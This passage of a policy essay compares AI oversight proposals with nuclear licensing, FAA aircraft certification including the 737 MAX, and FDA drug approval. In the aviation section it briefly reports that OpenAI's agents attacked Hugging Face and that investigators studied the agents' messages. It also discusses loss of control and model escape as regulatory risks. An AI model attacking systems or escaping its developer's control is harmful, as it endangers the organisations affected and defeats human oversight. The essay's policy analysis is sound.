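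The best breakdown of causes is by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. Using itemised American cost estimates, they found that indirect costs, such as office engineering work, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. They then examined the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of that rise to engineering and design changes, many made for safety, and roughly 70 per cent to changes in how the work went on site. In recent projects, tasks took workers up to 13 times as long as the industry had expected. Like Lovering's team, they excluded interest from their costs.

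The 30 per cent is a poor measure of what regulation costs. Some design changes had nothing to do with safety rules, and the rules caused some of the slow work, for instance when a crew waited for an inspector or tore out a pipe because the requirements had changed. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who campaigned for nuclear power, counted such delays and rework as costs of regulation and claimed in 1990 that tightening rules had quadrupled the price of a plant. The true share probably lies between these figures, but no study has isolated it.

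The effect of lost experience is also hard to separate from that of regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later American plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first one, though costs usually fall when people repeat a task. The country then almost stopped building reactors. Two new ones at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. Construction had begun before the detailed design was complete, and few of the workers had ever built a reactor.

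The timing of cancelled orders also makes it hard to blame regulation alone. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident led to many of the strictest rules. Regulators were already adding requirements in those years, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing had become expensive.

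### Deaths from the alternatives

Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at the website Our World in Data, has combined several studies into a comparison of energy sources that covers accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
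| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl, which many people consider too low, and 2,314 from Fukushima, nearly all caused by the stress of evacuation. The world's reactors had produced about 97,000 terawatt-hours when Ritchie made the calculation, so with 9,000 deaths from Chernobyl, a World Health Organization figure, the nuclear rate would be about 0.12 deaths per terawatt-hour. With 60,000, the upper estimate in a 2006 report by Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, it would be about 0.6, still well below gas. A few estimates are higher. The highest, a widely criticised 985,000 from Alexey Yablokov and colleagues in 2009, would put the rate at about 10, above gas but below coal. The coal figure comes from European plants and would be lower for a plant with modern filters and higher for a dirty one, but no plausible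 correction would make coal safer than nuclear power.

Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to model how each plant responds to demand, prices and other conditions, then estimated how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost to society was about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 put the cost lower, at 3 to 8 billion euros, still mostly from deaths. In both versions, the cost was much larger than any reasonable estimate of the cost of the accidents and waste that Germany avoided.

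Japan shut its reactors after Fukushima as well, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that the higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, which caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014.

These studies show that closing working reactors can be deadly. They are weaker evidence about safety rules, because Germany and Japan stopped reactors by political decision and the plants were already paid for. Measuring the harm from regulation requires an estimate of how many more reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules. Peter Lang attempted something similar in 2017 by extending the falling costs and rapid growth of the 1960s, and concluded that the world could have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths. But he assumed that those trends would have continued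 for half a century, and his figure includes the effects of everything that ended them, not only regulation. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen made a more cautious estimate in 2013, that the reactors people did build had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution.

### As low as reasonably achievable

Reformers' most specific complaint is about radiation doses. American rules limit the dose that a licensed facility may give a member of the public to 100 millirem a year, and a worker's dose to 5,000. KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* explains that, even below those limits, operators have for 50 years had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle called ALARA.

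ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero. A common estimate is a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer for every 100,000 millirem, so 100 millirem would carry a chance of 1 in 20,000. If a million people each received that dose, the model would predict 50 deaths, while a model with a safe threshold above 100 millirem would predict none.

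Counting deaths can't settle the matter, because about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers. About 200,000 of those million people would die of them anyway, and chance alone would move that total by several hundred. The main evidence for the linear model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, whose cancer rates rise in proportion to dose down to about 10,000 millirem. Below that, scientists have to extrapolate. Critics point out that cells repair damaged DNA, and some claim that small doses are good for people. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions based on that claim because no authoritative scientific body supported using it to set rules.

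A stronger criticism is that "reasonably achievable" sets no point at which operators can stop adding protection. Devanney, the nuclear power blogger, argues that regulators tend to judge what is reasonable by what a plant can afford. If a builder finds a way to save money, the regulator can ask it to spend the savings on more protection, so nuclear power never gets cheaper than its competitors.

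The NRC now accepts a milder version of this. In its July 2026 proposal to abolish ALARA, it says that inspectors could enforce the principle inconsistently and that companies vary widely in what they will spend to avoid a dose. Companies generally spend more than the NRC's benchmark of roughly $5,000 for each 1,000 millirem that one person avoids. This suggests that companies choose much of the excess themselves, perhaps because they fear inspectors or because INPO, the operators' own inspection body, also tracks doses.

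The NRC expects its whole package of proposed changes to the radiation rules to save industry about $9.5 million a year. American reactors produce roughly 780 million megawatt-hours a year, so even if all the savings went to them, electricity would become only about one cent cheaper per megawatt-hour. The estimate omits effects that the NRC could not quantify, and designers of new reactors might save more. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that clearer rules would help designers choose shielding and materials, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). But if ALARA were a main reason nuclear power is expensive, abolishing it should save much more.

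### The defence of the dose rules

Heidy Khlaaf, who urged AI companies in 2023 to accept nuclear safety standards, has since defended those standards against the AI industry's demand for electricity. In November 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published a report she wrote with Sofia Guerra, another safety engineer. Guerra and Khlaaf acknowledge that the effects of low doses of radiation are uncertain, but note that some studies find higher risks than the linear model predicts and that critics tend to cite only studies that find lower risks. The main international bodies have considered both kinds of study and kept the model, because no alternative is supported by good data on people exposed to low doses.

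They also think critics misunderstand ALARA. The principle already requires operators to weigh the cost of reducing a dose against the benefit, so an operator that tries to eliminate every millirem is applying it badly. They would correct such practices and keep the principle. This seems the better remedy, since the NRC already puts a dollar value on avoided radiation and could tell operators to stop when further protection costs more than that. The NRC described ALARA in much the same way in 2021 and says the description is still accurate.

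Guerra and Khlaaf argue more broadly that governments are loosening nuclear safeguards to power AI. AI companies have asked for between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that even faster licensing could meet the demand in time. They add that people accepted some risk from reactors in return for electricity for their homes, and that the bargain changes if the electricity goes to data centres.

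The NRC's proposal lists global competition in AI among the reasons for urgent action, which supports their claim about the motive. But AI is not the only motive. The nuclear industry complained about ALARA long before it had data centres as customers, and Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to modernise reactor licensing in 2024, before Trump's executive orders.

Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to draft licensing documents, which Microsoft and the reactor maker Westinghouse have both promoted. They argue that the people responsible for a plant come to understand its dangers by writing its safety case, and that a company may miss this understanding if a model writes the document. The objection would apply equally to an AI developer that had its own model write the safety case for the next one.

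### Where licensing reform stands

The NRC has not abandoned the linear model, though Guerra and Khlaaf feared that the White House would make it do so. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency considered a threshold below which radiation would count as safe, but found that the evidence did not support one. Its proposal would replace ALARA with set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits.

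The NRC (2026) said the proposal would keep the existing dose limits, but it includes exceptions. Workers could exceed some annual limits if they stayed within multi-year limits, and the agency could approve variances from the public limits case by case. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Reuters that the change would expose people to more radiation just to save the industry money. The industry's trade association says plants will keep reducing doses, and they have some reason to, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC took comments until 31 August and had said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months.

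Most of the other changes are meant to save time. The NRC's broad rewrite of reactor licensing, proposed in July, runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Under the new hearing rule, the agency expects to complete most contested cases in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to National Law Review. In November the House of Representatives passed several nuclear bills (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). One would end hearings that nobody has requested. Another, passed by 394 votes to 3, would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants at their own risk before they have a final licence, which supporters say could save more than a year.

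Some of the reforms save very little. The Vanguard USA reports that the NRC estimates it will save about $390,000 a year by narrowing the work of its expert advisory committee. Staff cuts could also make the new deadlines harder to meet. FedScoop reports that the White House wants to remove nearly 200 more full-time posts, and an agency with fewer reviewers can meet a tight schedule only by working more efficiently or checking less.

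### What carries over to AI

Andreessen is right that delay can kill, and an authority that counts only accidents will be too strict. Germany's experience is a good warning against judging a ban by the dangers it removes without asking what people will use instead. With reactors, the replacement was coal, and economists could measure the coal plants' output hour by hour and estimate how many people the pollution killed.

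If an authority held back a frontier model, customers would use an older model, do the work themselves or buy from a competitor. The loss would be how much more they would have achieved with the new model, which nobody can observe. A drug regulator can at least use trial results to estimate how much a delay harms patients.

The harm from a delay also depends on its length. As an invented example, suppose a new model would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine. A six-month review would lead to 50,000 deaths that the model could have prevented. If the review guards against a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points. A ten-year ban would lead to a million preventable deaths and would have to lower the chance by more than one percentage point. People can justify almost any review by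 assuming that the model would save only 1,000 lives a year, or reject every review by assuming that catastrophe is impossible. Researchers can use decades of operating records and pollution research to rule out such extreme assumptions about reactors, but they have no comparable evidence about AI.

Nuclear power's low death rate doesn't show that strict rules were unnecessary, because the reactors operated under those rules, as Guerra and Khlaaf point out. The data also already include the worst reactor accidents, whereas the AI accident that most worries people like Yudkowsky and Soares would leave no one alive to record it.

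The nuclear losses grew so large because the slowdown lasted for decades, during which suppliers closed and skilled workers retired. An AI developer that waits six months would still have its engineers, code and model weights, and could probably catch up quickly. A long ban would be more like the nuclear case, as would a temporary rule that became permanent because no politician wanted to be blamed for lifting it.

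AI regulators can also avoid some of what made reactors expensive. Changing the requirements for a half-built plant can mean breaking up concrete. An AI developer can usually rerun tests at modest cost, but a new rule that stopped a large training run halfway could waste months of computing. Regulators therefore have reason to settle the rules before a run begins and keep them fixed until it ends, except in an emergency.

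Copying ALARA would be a worse mistake for AI than it was for reactors. Inspectors can measure radiation doses, and the NRC can put a dollar value on avoiding them. If a law required developers to make a model's risk as low as reasonably achievable, nobody could measure the remaining risk or say what reducing it further was worth. Specific requirements, such as keeping the weights secret or having a person approve certain actions, would at least let developers know when they had done enough.

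## Aircraft certification and the proposal for an FAA for AI

Airline flying has become extremely safe under thousands of specific requirements. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic named the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, as the model for regulating AI. A Singaporean minister drew a similar comparison in September. The FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

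### From the drawing board to the cockpit

An airline flight depends on separate approvals of the design, the individual aircraft, the airline and the pilots:

1. A manufacturer with a new design applies for a type certificate. It agrees with the FAA which standards apply, normally those in force on the date of application. The FAA adds special conditions for features that the standards did not foresee.
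2. The two sides agree how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each standard. The manufacturer then does the calculations and tests, which include bending a wing far beyond normal loads and firing dead birds into an engine. FAA engineers and pilots check some of the work themselves.
3. If the design meets the standards, the FAA issues the type certificate. The manufacturer needs a further approval to build copies, and each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate.
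4. The airline needs an operating certificate, which covers its maintenance and training. Its pilots need licences, usually after at least 1,500 hours of flying, and a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft.

The FAA has said that it usually takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft type and three to five years to certify a modified version of an existing one. After certification, the FAA can order owners to repair an aircraft or stop flying it.

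On a large airliner, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could cause one must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They guessed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours.

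To get aircraft software approved by the FAA, engineers trace each piece of critical code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercise every decision in it. The FAA does not ask for a failure rate. Nobody can do this tracing with a trained neural network, because its weights do not correspond to written requirements. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA proposes introducing such software gradually, starting with uses where a mistake would do little harm. An FAA for AI therefore couldn't simply borrow the FAA's software standards, because the FAA is still working out how they could apply to AI.

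### Investigation without blame

The National Transportation Safety Board, not the FAA, determines why an aircraft crashed. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s, partly because an investigation may show that the regulator was at fault. The board can only make recommendations, which the FAA must answer but may reject. Courts may not use the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages.

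International rules follow the same principle. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, explains that investigators establish what happened to prevent a repeat, without assigning blame or liability. He thinks AI needs the same culture. Pilots can also report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. The industry therefore learns from many errors that never lead to accidents.

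Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences as long as the issuing country meets minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO does not certify aircraft itself. Further agreements between pairs of authorities allow Europe's regulator, for example, to rely on much of the FAA's work on a new design instead of repeating it.

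Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines worldwide had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million, according to their trade association. Better engines, radar and flight simulators also improved safety, so these figures can't show how much certification contributed.

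### Amodei's proposal

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls cars, aircraft and drugs the best analogy for AI at its present stage, because all of them are essential to the economy and can kill many people if somebody designs or operates them badly. He wants an independent tester to examine the most capable models for four risks:

- attacks on computer systems
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over the AI
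- automated research that could speed up any of the other three

A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, could do the testing. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse a model's release.

He had opposed binding rules of this kind in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary policy that people following a fixed list of precautions could spend nearly all their compliance effort on things that turned out not to matter, and still miss the largest risks. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to write rules about, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model proved so good at finding ways into computer systems.

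Amodei also expects the aviation comparison to stop applying. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. He would then want stricter measures, but he does not say what they would be or how anyone would know when to adopt them. This is a serious gap, because governments control who may possess plutonium rather than testing it and then letting companies sell it to the public. By September he was already calling for the whole industry to slow down.

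Anthropic (2026) published the details in a separate document the same month. The rules would apply only to developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP but earned $200 million and spent $600 million would be exempt, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make more sense.

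Anthropic's proposed framework resembles the FAA less than Amodei's essay suggests. It would give the government something like the FAA's power to ground aircraft, but much less of its power to block a new design until it is certified. Developers would test their own models and publish the results at release, without needing a certificate first. At least every six months, they would also publish a report on their overall risks. An independent evaluator would review it, with access to the unredacted version and the company's best models. The government could step in if the developer skipped the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either found a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies range from fines to restrictions on models already in use, though such restrictions can't stop people from running weights they have already downloaded.

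### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a different plan to Congress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with their developers, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before public release. It could recommend precautions but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, for instance for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it had done about them, and would remain liable for severe harm.

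Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that an evaluator without the power to refuse is not really a gate. She considers publicity and liability workable for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She also points out that the rule granting automatic permission when a review runs late would be weakest when evaluators were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. An aircraft manufacturer whose review runs late has to wait.

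OpenAI's plan would stop officials from holding up a model out of political dislike. It would also guard against delays, which are a reasonable concern because new agencies often struggle with their first deadlines. But the plan protects the company from a slow or hostile government much better than it protects the public from a dangerous model.

### What legislators have done

Neither plan has led to a federal law. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For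 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| | FAA | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the product | Manufacturer's staff and FAA | Developer, then an independent evaluator | CAISI | Licensed assessors |
| Permission needed before release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who can stop it | FAA | An agency, possibly through a court | Nobody | Commerce secretary |

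In October Anthropic took its own draft bill to Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, describes narrower terms than those of the June framework. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, as if the FAA had to go to court before grounding an aircraft. It could do so only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

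Other proposals resemble the FAA less. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a Senate bill that would give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a frontier model before release. It also reports that the Treasury secretary has discussed a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

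The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. President Trump would still have to sign it.

Singapore has talked about aviation more than any other government but has not yet proposed an FAA for AI. On 17 September its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, wrote that passengers trust flying because thousands of standards govern how people build, service and fly aircraft. According to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, she said AI would need "similar set-ups" in time, though its safeguards still need research and testing. She cited a testing toolkit,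 a safety institute and written guidance for companies as examples of what Singapore already has.

The concrete proposal that followed was a pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, asked a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission to start one. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he wants it to include near misses that existing rules do not require anyone to report. Learning from accidents is probably the easiest part of aviation safety to copy, since countries can exchange reports before they agree on what a safe model is.

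### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011, after Airbus began selling a more efficient version of the rival A320, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing could then apply to amend an existing type certificate, and airlines could move their pilots to the new version with little retraining. Boeing promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

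The new engines sat further forward and higher, and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle.

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did such work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The FAA eventually delegated most of the work on the MAX, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents with delegated authority said they perceived undue pressure.

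During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software could now act repeatedly, and one faulty sensor was enough to activate it. Key FAA engineers did not learn of these changes. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within about four seconds, but its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

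On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

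China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA waited until 13 March. By then the fleet had made roughly half a million flights. If the MAX had been as safe as the average airliner in 2024, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in that many flights would have been about one in 300. Statistically, a single crash could still have been bad luck, but investigators had already learned from the Lion Air flight recorder what MCAS did.

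The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. In the repaired version, MCAS compares two sensors and switches off if they disagree, activates only once per event, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also train in a simulator for its failure. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and Europe's regulator did so two months later after its own review. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. By then, Congress had required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who does delegated work and had made it illegal to pressure them.

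### What the MAX means for accredited testers

The evaluators Anthropic proposes would come from outside the developer and would not be allowed a financial interest in it, which is a real improvement on Boeing, whose reviewers were its own employees. Under the October draft, however, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, so an evaluator who hoped for next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop around for an easy evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. That would help a good deal, but it requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and hardly any exist yet.

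Khan thinks government employees could do the testing. Accredited private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, as with aircraft parts, but only about five companies develop frontier models. The difficulty is pay, because the people CAISI needs can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. A draft of the House legislation implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. In a letter to the Senate published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition leaves open who should do the testing but insists that the audits be independent and that the government set the standards.

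Independent review alone would not have caught the MCAS fault, because the original safety assessment described a weaker version of the system. AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does. They give a model new tools, let it run for longer without supervision, or relax a filter that customers dislike. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have to publish new test results if a release was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards. But the developer would decide what counted as material, and the evaluator might not look again for months. Evaluators need to hear about such changes before they take effect.

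One of Anthropic's optional safeguards against government overreach would let the agency act only on specific failings listed in the law, never on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger but had otherwise followed the rules, an official who spotted it could do nothing. That restriction would have been dangerous in the case of the MAX. China was right to ground the plane before anyone had proved that the two crashes had the same cause.

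Anthropic has some reason to fear unchecked discretion. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A fair compromise would let the proposed agency act on its own judgement for a few weeks, then require it to convince a court.

### Where aviation differs

Aviation became safe largely by studying crashes. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, had a valid certificate when two of them broke up in the air in early 1954. Engineers put a Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights, until the metal tore. This revealed the cause of the crashes, and manufacturers everywhere changed how they designed and tested cabins. Aviation accidents have been limited enough in scale for the industry to survive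 them and learn from them. The two Comet crashes killed 56 people, and the worst accident in aviation history, a collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583.

Some AI accidents can be investigated much as air crashes are. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, outside investigators could read the agents' messages to one another, which are in some ways better evidence than a flight recorder. For break-ins of this kind, independent investigation and shared reports should work roughly as they do in aviation. Repairs are harder to trust, because although Boeing could change the rule that made MCAS act, a developer that retrains a model to stop one kind of behaviour can't be sure it has removed the cause. And if an accident could be as bad as Amodei fears for later systems, nobody could plan to learn from it. The Straits Times quotes Shahidi urging the AI industry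 not to wait for a catastrophe as aviation did.

Aircraft designs, like reactors, last far longer than AI models. Airlines still fly descendants of the 1967 Boeing 737, so a five-year certification can be worthwhile for a design used for decades. Reviewing only what has changed since an AI model's last version would save time, and OpenAI suggests thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. But regulators approved the 737 MAX through that kind of review. Boeing presented it as a modest change to a familiar aircraft, and had much to lose if regulators and airlines stopped seeing it that way.

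General-purpose AI also has no equivalent of the licensed pilot. Much of aviation safety depends on trained people who can take over when a machine fails, and MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was so dangerous partly because pilots did not know it existed. Anyone can use a general-purpose AI model without training, and companies deploy agents so that nobody has to watch each step. Certifying a model would therefore have to provide more of the safety than certifying an aircraft does.

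Alan Tan, who studies aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that no one disputes the need for aircraft safety, but there is little agreement on how much priority AI safety deserves. Countries recognise one another's aircraft certificates because they want roughly the same thing from an aircraft. But the Boeing 737 MAX damaged trust in those certificates, so Europe insisted on its own review.

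### Regulating jets before the jet engine

In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared calls for urgent control of superintelligent machines to a demand in 1925 for urgent rules on aircraft that could carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented, and that engineers likewise cannot work out how to control a superintelligence until they have at least the beginnings of a design for one. In his view, they did not yet have a design for anything as clever as a cat.

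The history of aviation only partly supports him. The United States began to regulate aircraft in 1926, a year after his imaginary date. It licensed pilots and certified the wood-and-fabric aeroplanes of the time, but wrote no rules for jets. When jets arrived in the 1950s, the country had to rewrite its rules, but it already had inspectors, test methods and a practice of investigating crashes, so it did not have to create the institutions in an emergency.

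LeCun's argument no longer works as an objection to Amodei's proposal after the events of 2026. AI agents have broken into real organisations, so the machines that need rules already exist, and testers can examine them for three of Amodei's four risks without a theory of superintelligence. Loss of control is the hardest risk to test for because, as Khan rightly says, nobody has an agreed way to measure it. LeCun could still reply that a program that breaks into computers is no more a superintelligence than a biplane is a jet. That is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards for machines nobody has built, but a poor one against having an inspectorate. Amodei himself used a milder version of this argument to explain why he waited until 2026.

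### Who gains from the rules

LeCun has also accused the leading AI companies of using safety to keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's essay would draw the same accusation. Critics had already made it against Sam Altman's licensing proposal in 2023. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders.

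Trump expressed the suspicion differently, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. In the 1920s, American aviation companies pressed for federal safety rules because the public was afraid to fly and the companies wanted customers. The resulting 1926 law still made flying safer.

Aviation also shows that governments can separate safety rules from protection for established companies. From 1938 a different agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and it admitted no new major airline in 40 years. Congress ended those controls in 1978 but kept the FAA's safety rules. New airlines appeared, fares fell, and flying continued to get safer. An AI law could likewise set safety standards and let any company that meets them enter the market.

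Anthropic answers the charge mostly through its thresholds. A company pays nothing for testing until it earns $500 million a year or spends $1 billion on research. If a full evaluation cost $10 million, an invented figure, it would take 1 per cent of that research budget. The thresholds answer the complaint about small start-ups fairly well, but they do less for a well-funded challenger that has just passed one, and they do not stop large companies from shaping the tests.

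Large companies may gain more from weak rules than from strict ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that by June 2026 the strictest state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Anthropic wrote that month that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed something at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in the framework. Anthropic's October draft would override some of California's rules in return for giving judges alone the power to halt models.

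## Drug approval and the proposal for an FDA for AI

Nobody can fully predict a drug's effects on the human body from its molecular structure, whereas engineers can predict roughly how an aircraft will fly from its drawings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires companies to test a new drug by experiment before they sell it. AI developers similarly can't predict a model's behaviour from its weights. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an AI regulator like the FDA, and in May 2026 one of President Trump's senior advisers made the same comparison. In June the government, which had no approval process for AI, forced one of the most capable models off the market.

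### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a molecule on cells and animals, mainly to find a dose that is unlikely to poison people. It then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and may begin the trials if the agency does not object within 30 days. The trials have three phases. The table gives average durations and success rates for 2011 to 2020, from an analysis by the industry association BIO and two data companies.

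| Stage | What it should establish | Average duration | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Whether a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, tolerate the drug | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Whether it seems to help up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Whether it beats a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
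| FDA review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about 8 per cent, so roughly one in 12 drugs that enter human trials reaches patients, after an average of 10.5 years. The FDA's review takes only about an eighth of that time, and the agency turns down few finished applications. Most failures are drugs that companies gave up after disappointing trials.

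During the review, FDA statisticians rerun the company's analyses from the raw data, and inspectors may visit the factory. Outside experts sometimes vote on whether the evidence is good enough. If the FDA approves the drug, it also approves a label that lists the diseases the drug is for, the doses and the warnings.

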